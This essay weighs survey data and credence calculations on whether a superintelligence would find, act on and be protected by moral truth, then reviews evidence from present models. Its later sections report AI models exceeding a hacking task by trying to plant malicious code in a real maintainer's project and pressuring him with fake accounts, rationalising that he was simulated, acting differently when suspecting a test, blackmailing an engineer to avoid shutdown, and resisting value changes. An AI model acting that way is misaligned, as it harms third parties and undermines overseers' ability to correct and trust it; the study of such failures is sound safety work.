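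The Kantian view best supports the hope of moral convergence. Kantians think every rational agent is subject to moral requirements because it is rational, whatever it wants. Aristotelians connect good practical reasoning with good character and a flourishing life. In Aristotle's account, people acquire good character through upbringing and practice, and what counts as flourishing depends on the kind of creature. It is hard to say what this would imply for a machine that had no childhood and isn't an animal.

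Most respondents favored an alternative to the Humean view, but a Kantian can think a paperclip maximiser is irrational and still expect it to keep making paperclips.

### Content

Bourget and Chalmers did not ask whether a superintelligence that did the right thing would leave humanity safe. Several of their questions are relevant, although these are about people's choices in ordinary life or in simple thought experiments.

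| Question | Accepted or leaned toward | People who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Normative ethics | virtue ethics 37.0%, deontology 32.1%, consequentialism 30.6% | 1,741 |
| Pushing one man off a footbridge to save five | don't push 56.0%, push 22.0% | 1,740 |
| Well-being | objective list 53.2%, desire satisfaction 18.6%, hedonism 12.7% | 967 |
| Environmental ethics | non-anthropocentric 50.7%, anthropocentric 42.3% | 890 |

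Consequentialism is the moral theory most likely to imply that an AI should replace humanity with happier beings. Fewer than a third of respondents favored it, even counting those who also endorsed another theory, and only 21.4% chose it alone. Even they need not be maximisers, since some consequentialists think a good outcome is enough even if a better one is possible.

The footbridge case is a more direct test of whether it is right to kill someone for the greater good. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a bridge into its path. Only 22.0% of respondents would push him, but 63.4% would divert a trolley from five people onto a side track, where it would kill one. Most philosophers apparently don't think killing is always wrong when it saves more lives, and even an AI that refused to kill anyone could still replace humanity.

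The share of respondents who would divert the trolley also differed by about 12 percentage points depending on which of the two trolley questions they saw first. Earlier studies had found similar effects in philosophers and laypeople. If question order can change this many philosophers' answers about killing, it would be unwise to base a precise estimate of the content condition on those answers.

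Hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory behind Bostrom's hedonium example, has very little support, because it requires hedonism about well-being, which only 12.7% of respondents favored. About half thought that well-being consists of several goods, which might include knowledge and friendship as well as pleasure. Hedonism's low support is only partly reassuring, because Shulman and Bostrom's argument about super-beneficiaries doesn't depend on hedonism.

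The answers on environmental ethics are the hardest to interpret. People with a non-anthropocentric view think that at least some of nature matters for its own sake, not just because humans use or enjoy it. An AI that agreed might protect wolves and forests from people, but it could do that without getting rid of people. An anthropocentric morality would put humans first, but someone might hold it only because they were comparing humans with rivers and wolves, and they might change their mind about conscious machines.

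The answers about eating animals may be more relevant, because they concern how a powerful species should treat a much weaker one. About 45% of respondents thought it is ordinarily wrong to eat meat, and 48% thought it is permissible to eat meat and other animal products. If it is permissible for humans to kill animals for fairly minor benefits, it might also be permissible for a superintelligence to kill humans for such benefits. Defenders of meat-eating often reply that humans have rights because they can reason and make plans. This would not protect humans if the AI set a higher standard that they failed to meet.

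None of these questions can provide a probability that the moral truth would leave humans safe. At most, they show that the theory behind the most famous moral argument for replacing humanity is unpopular among philosophers, and that most of them would refuse to push one person to his death to save several others.

### Specialists and laypeople

Specialists may understand their subject better, so their answers are worth considering separately. A version of the essay *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* on the Effective Altruism Forum gives answers by field. Apart from the first row, the figures are for departments comparable to those in the 2009 survey.

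| Group | Realist | Anti-realist | Internalist | Externalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2020 respondents | 62% | 26% | 41% | 39% |
| Comparable departments | 62% | 27% | 38% | 42% |
| Meta-ethicists | 68% | 22% | 35% | 47% |
| Normative ethicists | 74% | 16% | 34% | 51% |
| Applied ethicists | 67% | 23% | 53% | 37% |

Meta-ethicists, who study the nature of morality, are slightly more likely than other philosophers to be realists and externalists. But only 94 of them answered the question about realism, so chance could easily have moved the share of realists by nine percentage points either way. Realism and externalism together are discouraging for the hope of moral convergence, because they imply that an AI could know the moral truth and not care about it.

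Meta-ethicists also tend to prefer non-naturalism to naturalist realism, while philosophers in general tend to prefer naturalist realism. Among the 68 meta-ethicists who answered the more detailed question, 37% favored non-naturalism and 29% naturalist realism. Non-naturalists face the hardest version of the access problem, so someone who raises their estimate of realism because of meta-ethicists' views may have to lower their estimate of access.

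Laypeople seem much less inclined toward moral realism than philosophers are. Pölzler and Wright (2020), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, tried to measure laypeople's views with a better design than earlier studies. Most of their participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that the truth of a moral claim depends on their own moral beliefs and on those dominant in their culture.

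This weakens some realists' argument that philosophers have a reason to presume morality is objective because ordinary people experience it that way. But laypeople may not understand the questions as researchers intend. The LessWrong commenter who studies this reports considerable evidence that participants interpret the same question differently. A person who says that morality is "relative" may mean only that customs vary, or that it is rude to judge foreigners. Lay surveys should count for less than philosophers' answers in an estimate of P(realism), and could reasonably be given almost no weight.

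### From a share of experts to a credence

The 62.1% is a share of the philosophers surveyed, and for several reasons it might differ from the probability that moral realism is true.

The survey doesn't record how confident people were, so a philosopher who barely leans toward realism counts as much as one who is certain of it. The same result is therefore consistent with different average credences in realism. If all the realists in the survey are 60% confident of it and everyone else gives it a 10% chance, the average is 41%. If the realists are 95% confident and everyone else gives it a 40% chance, the average is 74%.

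Even an average credence would be useful only if philosophers' opinions tend to be correct. People trust cardiologists about heart disease partly because their patients often get better, but nobody can check philosophers' answers about moral realism that way. Bourget and Chalmers say it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth, so they don't claim that their surveys are a guide to the truth. They present the results as useful to historians, and to philosophers who want to know which views are common in their profession.

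Philosophers' opinions are not independent, so a large majority is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Philosophers read the same books, learn from one another and share many of the same intuitions, and if those intuitions are wrong, most of them will make the same mistake. Treating their opinions as independent leads to an absurd conclusion. In the 2020 survey, 1,067 people favored realism and 449 favored anti-realism, a difference of 618. If each had reached a view independently and had only a 51% chance of being right, someone who began at even odds should conclude that the odds in favor of realism are more than 50 billion to one.

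Treating the majority as a single piece of evidence is more sensible. Suppose you start with a 50% credence in realism, and think there is a 70% chance that most philosophers would favor it if it were true and a 50% chance if it were false. Your credence should then rise to about 58% (0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.5)). If Street is right that evolution would have given people the same moral beliefs whether or not those beliefs were true, the two chances might be nearly equal, in which case your credence should barely change.

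Specialists' opinions are harder to use as evidence because people may choose a field based on views they already hold. Among philosophers of religion who took a side, 78% believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. It seems likely that many chose the subject because they already believed, though perhaps studying the arguments persuaded them. Similarly, people who feel strongly that some acts are really wrong may be more likely to spend their careers on ethics. The fact that 74% of normative ethicists are realists could reflect this as much as expertise.

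Relying on the survey also risks counting the same evidence twice. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* declines to defer to the majority of specialists on a question in decision theory, because the arguments that persuaded them are already known and "argument screens off authority". A reader who has carefully considered the case for and against realism could discount the 62% for the same reason. But people can know an argument and misjudge its strength, and disagreement from hundreds of people who spent years on the subject is some evidence that you have. A reader who has only begun to consider the arguments should give the survey more weight than one who has studied them in depth.

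The surveys could reasonably support a credence of 50% to 65% in moral realism for someone who starts near even odds. Credence in a moral truth that is independent of everyone's attitudes should be lower, since only about half of respondents clearly chose a view of that kind.

Existing surveys provide no comparable starting point for the other three conditions. Future surveys could provide one by asking realists whether any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover the moral truth, whether it would act on it, and whether humans would survive if it did.

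## How far the conditions stand or fall together

The chance that all four conditions hold depends on how likely each one is and on whether one holding makes the others more or less likely, so even reliable survey figures for each condition would not be enough to settle it. Realism and internalism are a convenient example because PhilPapers surveyed philosophers on both.

### How much two views can overlap

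Among respondents to the 2020 PhilPapers survey who took a side, about 70% were moral realists and 51% were internalists. With those proportions, between 21% and 51% would hold both views. The share is lowest if all the anti-realists, who make up 30%, are internalists, which leaves 21% who are both internalists and realists. It is highest if every internalist is a realist. If the answers to the two questions were independent, the share would be 0.70 × 0.51, or about 36%.

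The same limits apply to one person's credences. The probability that two claims are both true can't be higher than the smaller of their probabilities. It can't be lower than the sum of their probabilities minus 1, or zero if that is negative. Someone who gives one claim 70% and another 51% can consistently give anything from 21% to 51% to both being true. Multiplying the two probabilities is correct only if learning that one claim is true wouldn't change their credence in the other.

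The range of possible probabilities that all the conditions hold widens as conditions are added. For four conditions at 50% each, multiplication gives about 6%, but the true probability could be anything from 0% to 50%.

### What the surveys found

A correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two sets of answers go together. It is 1 if they match perfectly, 0 if they show no overall tendency either way, and −1 if they are perfectly opposed.

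PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations* reports that, in the 2009 survey, moral realism correlated with externalism at r = 0.194, so realists were somewhat more likely than anti-realists to think that a person can sincerely judge an act wrong and feel no motivation to avoid it. This is awkward for Häggström's version of the hope, which needs both realism and a strong form of internalism.

If p and q are the shares who hold each view, the share who hold both is:

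pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Realism was correlated with externalism, so r for realism and internalism is −0.194. With the 2020 shares, the formula gives 0.357 − 0.044, so about 31% would accept both realism and internalism, compared with 36% if the answers were independent. About 45% of realists would then be internalists, compared with 66% of anti-realists.

This is only an illustration, because it combines shares from 2020 with a correlation from 2009, when the survey covered a narrower set of departments. It also treats graded answers as yes or no. In the 2020 data, doing so lowers the strongest correlations between internalism and any other view from 0.22 to about 0.19.

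The 2020 PhilPapers results narrow the range for the share of philosophers who hold both internalism and realism. All the reported correlations between internalism and other philosophical views lie between −0.18 and 0.22. Wherever the correlation with realism falls between those values, the formula gives a share between about 32% and 41%. Since the correlation could be positive, zero or negative, the 2009 pattern could have persisted, disappeared or reversed.

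Several other correlations bear on the four conditions:

| Views | Year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Realism and cognitivism | 2020 | 0.60 |
| Cognitivism and externalism | 2009 | 0.17 |
| Realism and the Humean view of practical reason | 2020 | −0.40 |
| Consequentialism and the Humean view | 2020 | 0.49 |
| Deontology and the Kantian view of practical reason | 2020 | 0.50 |
| Consequentialism and anti-realism | 2009 | 0.17 |

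Views of practical reason correlate strongly with views on realism and normative ethics. By a very rough application of the same formula, about one in five realists accepts the Humean view that reasons depend on what an agent already wants, compared with nearly three in five anti-realists. About four in five Kantians are deontologists, compared with one in five other philosophers.

Most views are much less closely connected. Ten answers from the 2020 survey, chosen one at a time to best predict all the others, explained only about 12% of the variation in the rest.

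### Opinions, theories and credences

"Correlation" can mean a pattern in people's opinions, which is easy to confuse with a logical link between theories or with dependence between one person's credences. Only the dependence between credences belongs in the formula for benign convergence.

Opinions can correlate for reasons unrelated to whether they are true. In 2009, externalism about moral motivation correlated more strongly with externalism about mental content (0.218) than with moral realism. Externalism about mental content is the view that what a person is thinking about depends partly on their surroundings. Despite the shared name, it has no obvious bearing on moral motivation. Perhaps the same teachers passed on both views, or both appeal to the same kind of person.

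Virtue ethicists' answers to Newcomb's problem raise a similar puzzle. In the problem, you can take a closed box alone or also take a second box that holds a small sum. A very reliable predictor has put a fortune in the closed box only if it expected you to leave the second. Most philosophers who took a side in 2020 would take both boxes, but virtue ethicists preferred one box by 112 to 100. The discussion under *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* includes two explanations. One is that virtue ethics is about being a certain kind of person, which is what a predictor would respond to. The other is that virtue ethicists have weaker social ties to mainstream analytic philosophy, where taking two boxes is popular. Either explanation would produce the same correlation, but only the first would be a real link between the theories rather than a fact about philosophers.

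Moral realists in 2020 also tended to think that aesthetic value is objective (0.49) and that life has an objective meaning (0.48). Neither view follows from moral realism. Some people may just find it easier to believe in truths that don't depend on us.

Surveys could also exaggerate the link between realism and access. In 2009, realists were more likely than anti-realists to believe in knowledge that doesn't rest on experience (a correlation of 0.229). One reason may be that people who think moral truths are unknowable have little reason to believe in them, so few call themselves realists. But a moral truth could exist even if nobody could discover it.

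Logical links, by contrast, hold whatever anyone thinks. Realism implies cognitivism, so every consistent realist is a cognitivist. According to Econlib (2010), the 2009 correlation between these two views was surprisingly low, given that the connection is nearly a tautology.

The correlation between cognitivism and realism is below 1 partly because more respondents accept cognitivism, as one would expect of the weaker view. Among 2020 respondents who took a side, 77% were cognitivists and 70% were realists. With those shares, the correlation could not exceed about 0.84 even if every realist were a cognitivist. The actual correlation of 0.60 suggests that roughly 7% of realists rejected cognitivism.

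Some of those realists may have been inconsistent, and others may have meant something unusual by "realism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Crispin Wright's remark that someone who declares herself a realist has probably "accomplished little more than to clear her throat". If a strict implication can produce a correlation of only 0.60, a correlation of 0.194 is a poor guide to how closely two theories are connected.

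Two of a person's credences are dependent if learning that one claim is true should change their confidence in the other. Suppose Anna gives realism 70% and internalism 50%. To work out the probability that both are true, she has to ask how likely internalism would be if realism were true. She can answer this without knowing what anyone else believes.

A survey can find a correlation between two views even if every respondent considers them unrelated. Suppose a professor in one philosophy department has convinced everyone there of realism and externalism, while a professor in another has convinced everyone there of anti-realism and internalism. A survey of both departments would find a perfect correlation between realism and externalism, even if nobody surveyed thinks that one view supports the other.

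The opposite can happen too. If every forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain and a 50% chance of wet pavements, a survey will find no variation between forecasters, even though each is sure that the pavements will be wet if it rains.

Survey correlations are still useful clues. If philosophers who accept one view tend to reject another, they may know of an argument that connects the two. Anyone estimating the chance of benign convergence should look for that argument and adjust their credences based on its strength.

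### Why realists might become externalists

There is a well-known argument of this kind for realism and externalism. Three claims each seem plausible:

- Moral judgments are beliefs.
- Moral judgments motivate by themselves.
- Beliefs never motivate by themselves, because motivation also requires a desire.

Three claims can't all be true: moral judgments are beliefs, moral judgments necessarily motivate, and belief alone never motivates anyone. Michael Smith built *The Moral Problem* around this conflict. An anti-realist can escape it by denying that moral judgments are beliefs. A realist can't, so she has to give up one of the other two claims. If she agrees with Hume that belief alone never motivates anyone, she has to become an externalist and deny that moral judgments necessarily motivate. This would explain why both realism and cognitivism correlated with externalism in the 2009 PhilPapers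 Survey.

The argument also limits what one person can consistently believe. Suppose you are 60% confident in Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate, and would stay 60% confident if you learned that moral realism was true. Then, assuming realism, you can give at most a 40% probability to the claim that moral judgments motivate by themselves. Your confidence in that claim could be higher without the assumption, because moral judgments might not be beliefs.

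Some forms of internalism avoid this limit. In his own version, Smith claims only that practically rational people are motivated by their moral judgments, and he thinks being rational can include having the right desires. The limit also doesn't apply to an AI whose training happened to make it want to do whatever is right, since it already has the desire Hume thought necessary.

### How the kind of moral truth affects the other conditions

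Mind-independent moral truth is the hardest kind to know. The dissertation *Kantian Constitutivism as an Alternative to Moral Realism* calls evolutionary debunking arguments, such as Street's, the most pressing problem about knowledge for every non-naturalist account of objective morality. It concludes that these arguments are not strong enough to refute non-naturalism. Still, someone who finds them even partly convincing should give access a lower probability if moral truth is mind-independent.

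Anyone who uses Street's argument to doubt that an AI would find the moral truth should also be less sure what that truth is. Most people would say it obviously forbids killing everyone, and their evidence is that killing everyone seems so clearly wrong. This evidence is weak if moral truth is independent of human minds and evolution shaped human convictions without regard to it.

The reliability of human moral convictions affects both access (whether an AI finds the moral truth) and content (whether that truth is safe for humans). Suppose there is a 50% chance that these convictions are roughly right. If they are, an AI trained on human writing has a good starting point, so it might have a 60% chance of finding the truth, and the truth might have a 90% chance of being safe. If they are wrong, those chances might be 20% and 50%. Averaged over the two cases, the chances are 40% for access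 and 70% for content, which multiply to 28%. But the chance that both hold is 32% (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5), because the AI is more likely to find the truth when the truth is more likely to be safe.

These numbers are invented. The effect would be smaller for an AI that could find moral truth by reasoning alone, because its success would not depend on a good starting point and so would be weaker evidence that human convictions are right.

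Moral truths that consist in ordinary natural facts might be easier to know. *Realism Moral* (2014) lists several properties that philosophers have identified with being valuable, including being pleasant, being something a person would still prefer with full information, and being something an impartial spectator would approve of. Any of these proposals makes it easy to explain how value is related to the rest of the world. But they differ greatly in what they imply about motivation and the content of morality, and a preference-based account also has to specify whose preferences count.

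| What makes something valuable | Access | Motivation | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is pleasant | fairly easy, if the AI can tell which minds feel pleasure | only if the AI cares about pleasure in others | might favor replacing people with happier minds |
| An informed version of the AI would prefer it | easy | strong, because the AI's own preferences decide | depends on the AI's goals |
| Informed humans would prefer it | fairly easy, by predicting people | only if the AI cares what humans want | probably safe |
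| An impartial spectator would approve of it | moderate | only if the AI cares about impartial approval | depends on how the spectator weighs humans against other minds |
| It is good independently of every mind | hard | uncertain | uncertain, and possibly strange |

None of these accounts makes all three conditions likely, so it is a mistake to estimate each condition separately with whichever account suits it best in mind. For example, someone might consider the accounts based on the AI's preferences and on human preferences equally likely, and ignore the rest. They might give motivation a 95% chance and content 5% on the first account, and motivation 10% and content 90% on the second. The averages are 52.5% for motivation and 47.5% for content, which multiply to about 25%. But the chance that both conditions hold is about 7% (0.5 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9). Most of the 25% comes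 from combining the first account's estimate for motivation with the second's estimate for content.

Neither account is strictly realist, but someone who says morality is "real" may mean something like one of them. If so, their high credence in realism should come with a low credence in either motivation or content.

The safer approach is to estimate the probabilities of access, motivation and content under each account of moral truth, multiply them, and then average the products across accounts.

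### Would a morality that binds every agent protect people?

Kantian ethics may offer the best reason to think the conditions could hold together. Constitutivists think certain requirements come from being an agent, much as the rules of chess apply to anyone who plays it. A person can stop playing chess but can't choose to do anything without being an agent. *Kantian Constitutivism as an Alternative to Moral Realism* argues that such a view could explain why moral requirements are objective and apply to people regardless of what they want, while avoiding the problems of realism.

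The Kantian view is not strictly realist, because it makes morality depend on a standpoint. But every agent shares that standpoint, so an AI couldn't escape morality's requirements by having unusual goals. It could discover those requirements by thinking carefully about its own agency. They might also protect people, since Kant thought nobody may treat a rational being merely as a means. If Kant was right about all this, access and safe content would both be likely, and motivation would be more likely than on most other views.

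The survey correlations seem to fit this picture. Realists tend to reject the Humean view, and Kantians about practical reason tend to be deontologists, most of whom would forbid killing people to make room for happier beings. Consequentialists, whose theory is most likely to favor replacing humanity, tend to be Humeans. If they are right about both, a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to follow the moral truth. So if reason can move any agent to be moral, morality may also be more likely to protect people.

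However, Kant defended both views, so philosophers who admire him may accept them together. In the 2009 survey, philosophers who identified with Kant were slightly less likely than others to be externalists (r = −0.15). The correlation between deontology and Kantian practical reason might reflect Kant's influence more than any link between the two theories.

The conditions may be logically linked, though. If moral requirements come from agency itself, it would be natural for them to include respect for other agents. But the step from valuing one's own agency to valuing everyone's is one of the most disputed in Kantian ethics. A paperclip maximiser might accept that it must protect its own ability to make choices but see no reason to protect anyone else's.

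The correlation between realism and rejecting the Humean view is weaker support, because an agent can have a reason to act and still ignore it, and because many who reject the Humean view are Aristotelians rather than Kantians.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Kantian ethics has a 20% chance of being broadly right. If it is right, a superintelligence that knows the moral truth has a 60% chance of acting on it, and there is a 90% chance that the truth is safe for humans. If it is wrong, those chances are 10% and 60%. The average chances are 20% for motivation and 66% for content, and multiplying them gives about a 13% chance that both conditions hold. Multiplying within each case first, and then averaging the results, gives about 16%.

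The difference is small because the Kantian case has only a 20% chance of being true. For someone who gave it 5%, the same calculation would add less than one percentage point.

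## What present AI systems show about moral knowledge and conduct

Language models can now discuss almost any moral question, so they offer some evidence about whether a machine can learn ethics and whether learning it changes the machine's behaviour. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Lazar separates two abilities that roughly match access and motivation. Analytical competence means recognising moral reasons and knowing which acts they support. Practical competence means a readiness to act on those reasons. Either can exist without the other, and Lazar's experiments have mostly measured analytical competence.

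Lazar thinks today's models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, though until about mid-2022 he found the idea of an AI with any such competence fanciful. He assumes that people in a liberal democracy will disagree about deep moral questions, so he doesn't grade models against a list of correct answers. A model could therefore do well by his standard without having found the moral truth, and could even share every mistake in human ethics.

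### Do more capable models agree with one another?

If intelligence led to moral truth, more capable models should have more similar moral views, just as better students give more similar answers in an arithmetic exam. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found a trend like this in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They then calculated the values that best explained each model's choices.

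More capable models chose more consistently. The largest models had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, less than 1% of the time. More capable models also had more similar values, even across different model families.

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models agree because they trained on much of the same text. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that they can detect moral truth. Suppose, for illustration, that the models had a 95% chance of agreeing if they could detect moral truth and a 90% chance if they had only absorbed what people write. Someone who began at even odds between the two explanations would end up only 51% confident in the first. Many of the 500 outcomes, such as having a parrot, also have little to do with ethics, so agreement on them doesn't show a shared moral view.

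Some of the values were also very strange. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. No major moral theory ranks lives by nationality like this. The result fits Yetter Chappell's view that an outlook can be coherent and false. Mazeika and colleagues add that GPT-4o might deny such preferences if asked directly, in which case its stated principles would be better than its choices.

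Larger models were more opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, which is reassuring about their motivation, but they were also more opposed to having their values changed. That second preference fits Bostrom's expectation that AIs would protect their goals from change, though it doesn't mean that the models actively resist correction.

Agreement between models trained on very different material would be better evidence that they have access to moral truth. Lazar asks whether we would learn anything about the basis of moral concepts if models trained by different means came to represent those concepts similarly. If several models trained only on different defences of slavery all concluded that slavery was wrong, copying from the training material would be a poor explanation for their agreement.

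### Checked proofs and unchecked arguments

AI systems proved several famous open conjectures in mathematics in 2026. They discovered these truths by reasoning, which is how an AI would have to discover moral facts if non-naturalist realists are right. But ethics has no check comparable to verifying a proof. Taylor (2026) notes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that new results from an OpenAI system came with proofs that others could verify independently.

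*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, gave models some tasks that depend on judgment. The models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. They also designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

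In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, give a more detailed and somewhat more hopeful picture. Their index combines three tests:

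- Models rate 1,461 arguments about philosophy, decision theory, AI risk and similar subjects, and the researchers compare these ratings with those of human experts.
- Models state probabilities and preferences, which should be consistent. For example, a model shouldn't think that "A and B" is more likely than A.
- Models answer 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory.

In August 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the index, out of a realistic maximum of about 91. Models did best on the decision theory questions, which have definite answers, and Anthropic's Fable 5 got 98% of those right. The top scores for rating arguments were still well below the ceiling. But overall scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach that ceiling in about a year. If they are right, models are still behind experts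 in philosophy but are catching up.

Matching the experts would not prove that a model had access to moral truth. The score for rating arguments is the correlation between the model's ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation. Cooper rated nearly all the arguments, so a high score largely reflects agreement with Cooper. If the experts shared a mistaken intuition, a model whose ratings avoided the mistake would score lower.

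*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* explores whether developers could use these expert ratings to train models as well as test them. The ratings would then provide some of the feedback that a proof checker provides in mathematics. But a proof checker can verify a proof that would surprise every mathematician, while a model trained on the ratings would tend to pick up the raters' opinions, including any wrong ones.

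General ability is not a perfect guide to philosophical ability either. Fable 5 beat Anthropic's other models on many benchmarks but scored lower than Opus 5 on this index. Tests of moral reasoning are less developed. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* surveyed existing tests and found that most of them measure whether a model's answers reflect common human values. Few check whether it can identify the morally relevant features of a situation, apply a theory to them and justify a conclusion. A model could pass most current tests by knowing what people tend to approve of.

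### Attacks that models called harmful

Some of the most direct evidence about motivation comes from a security incident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well Anthropic's Mythos 5 could hack by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

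In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

During the attack, the model wrote that the maintainer was a simulated character. If it really believed this, its mistake may have been factual rather than moral. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated this by replaying the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue its task while a simulator made up realistic responses to its actions.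 Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

Adding evidence about the victim changed Mythos 5's answers about the attack but had no detectable effect on whether it attacked. After about four additions, it usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but after 16 it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

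Järviniemi and colleagues tested six other models from Anthropic and OpenAI. All except Anthropic's Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

These models resemble the amoralist, who knows that an act is wrong and doesn't care, but they may not have been thinking about the harm. Depending on the model, between 43% and 89% of the attacks involved no explicit reasoning about harm to real people. A driver who is late for work might likewise speed past a school without thinking about the children, even though he would agree, if asked, that it was dangerous.

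Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was engaging in a kind of "motivated reasoning". When they asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments that the maintainer wasn't. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real, a conclusion that would have given the model a reason to stop. Mythos 5 also made more of these mistakes than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. In a review of separate incidents involving its models, Anthropic found similar biased reasoning, as well as recklessness in pursuit of a task.

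Motivated reasoning would make an AI's access to moral truth depend on what it wanted. An AI that wanted to do something terrible might reason brilliantly about everything else and still find excuses to reject the moral truth that forbade it. Its answers to moral questions in ordinary conversation would then poorly predict what it would conclude when it had something to gain.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common such attacks are. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and its main reason when it didn't.

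| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
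| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | practical obstacles |

The last column makes GPT-5.5's clean record less impressive, because the model might have attacked if attacking had been easier. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5 and usually gave better reasons. But they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement was due to that suspicion. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it may have assumed that nobody could be hurt.

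### Teaching models why an act is wrong

Training can reduce this sort of misconduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) experimented on older Anthropic models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, that sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI about to be shut down can blackmail the engineer responsible. Across three kinds of dilemma, the model misbehaved 22% of the time.

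The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI doing the right thing in similar situations, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%. Misbehaviour fell to about 3% when the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, and to about 1% with a larger set of such examples.

A much smaller set of examples worked just as well, although it looked much less like the test. In these examples, a human faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Practising giving advice therefore taught the model to behave better when it had to act itself.

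This seems to support the hope that moral knowledge motivates, since showing the model why an act was wrong worked better than showing it what to do. But the model seems to have had much of the relevant knowledge before the training. In one earlier sample of its reasoning, it noted that using an engineer's affair as leverage could count as blackmail, called this an "ethical gray area", and did it anyway because a shutdown would stop it from pursuing its goal. After the training, it treated the same fact as a decisive reason not to act. Someone like John McDowell could say that it had come to understand blackmail properly, but an externalist could give the simpler explanation that the training made it care about what it already knew.

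The improvement also depended on which values the examples expressed. Anthropic's constitution describes how it wants Claude to behave. In the last step of preparing the advice examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers left this step out, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The model was learning from answers that already contained the morality its developers wanted, not discovering an independent morality by thinking about dilemmas.

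Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its conduct depended partly on the character it took itself to be playing. Fiction could also improve the model's expectations of how AIs behave. In a related experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. People also imitate characters they admire, but someone who believed that blackmail was wrong wouldn't usually change their mind because they were given a different name.

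It is unclear how far the benefits of such training extend. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved results on the test but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this direct training, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Training on the advice examples produced better results on a broader assessment, and the benefits of training on the constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

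But Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic has applied their methods to every production model since Opus 4.5. Mythos 5 presumably had this kind of training too, yet it attacked a stranger's project. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may affect how a model answers direct questions more than how it behaves on long, difficult tasks. The danger from an unaligned superintelligence would come mainly from its behavior on such tasks.

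### From present models to a superintelligence

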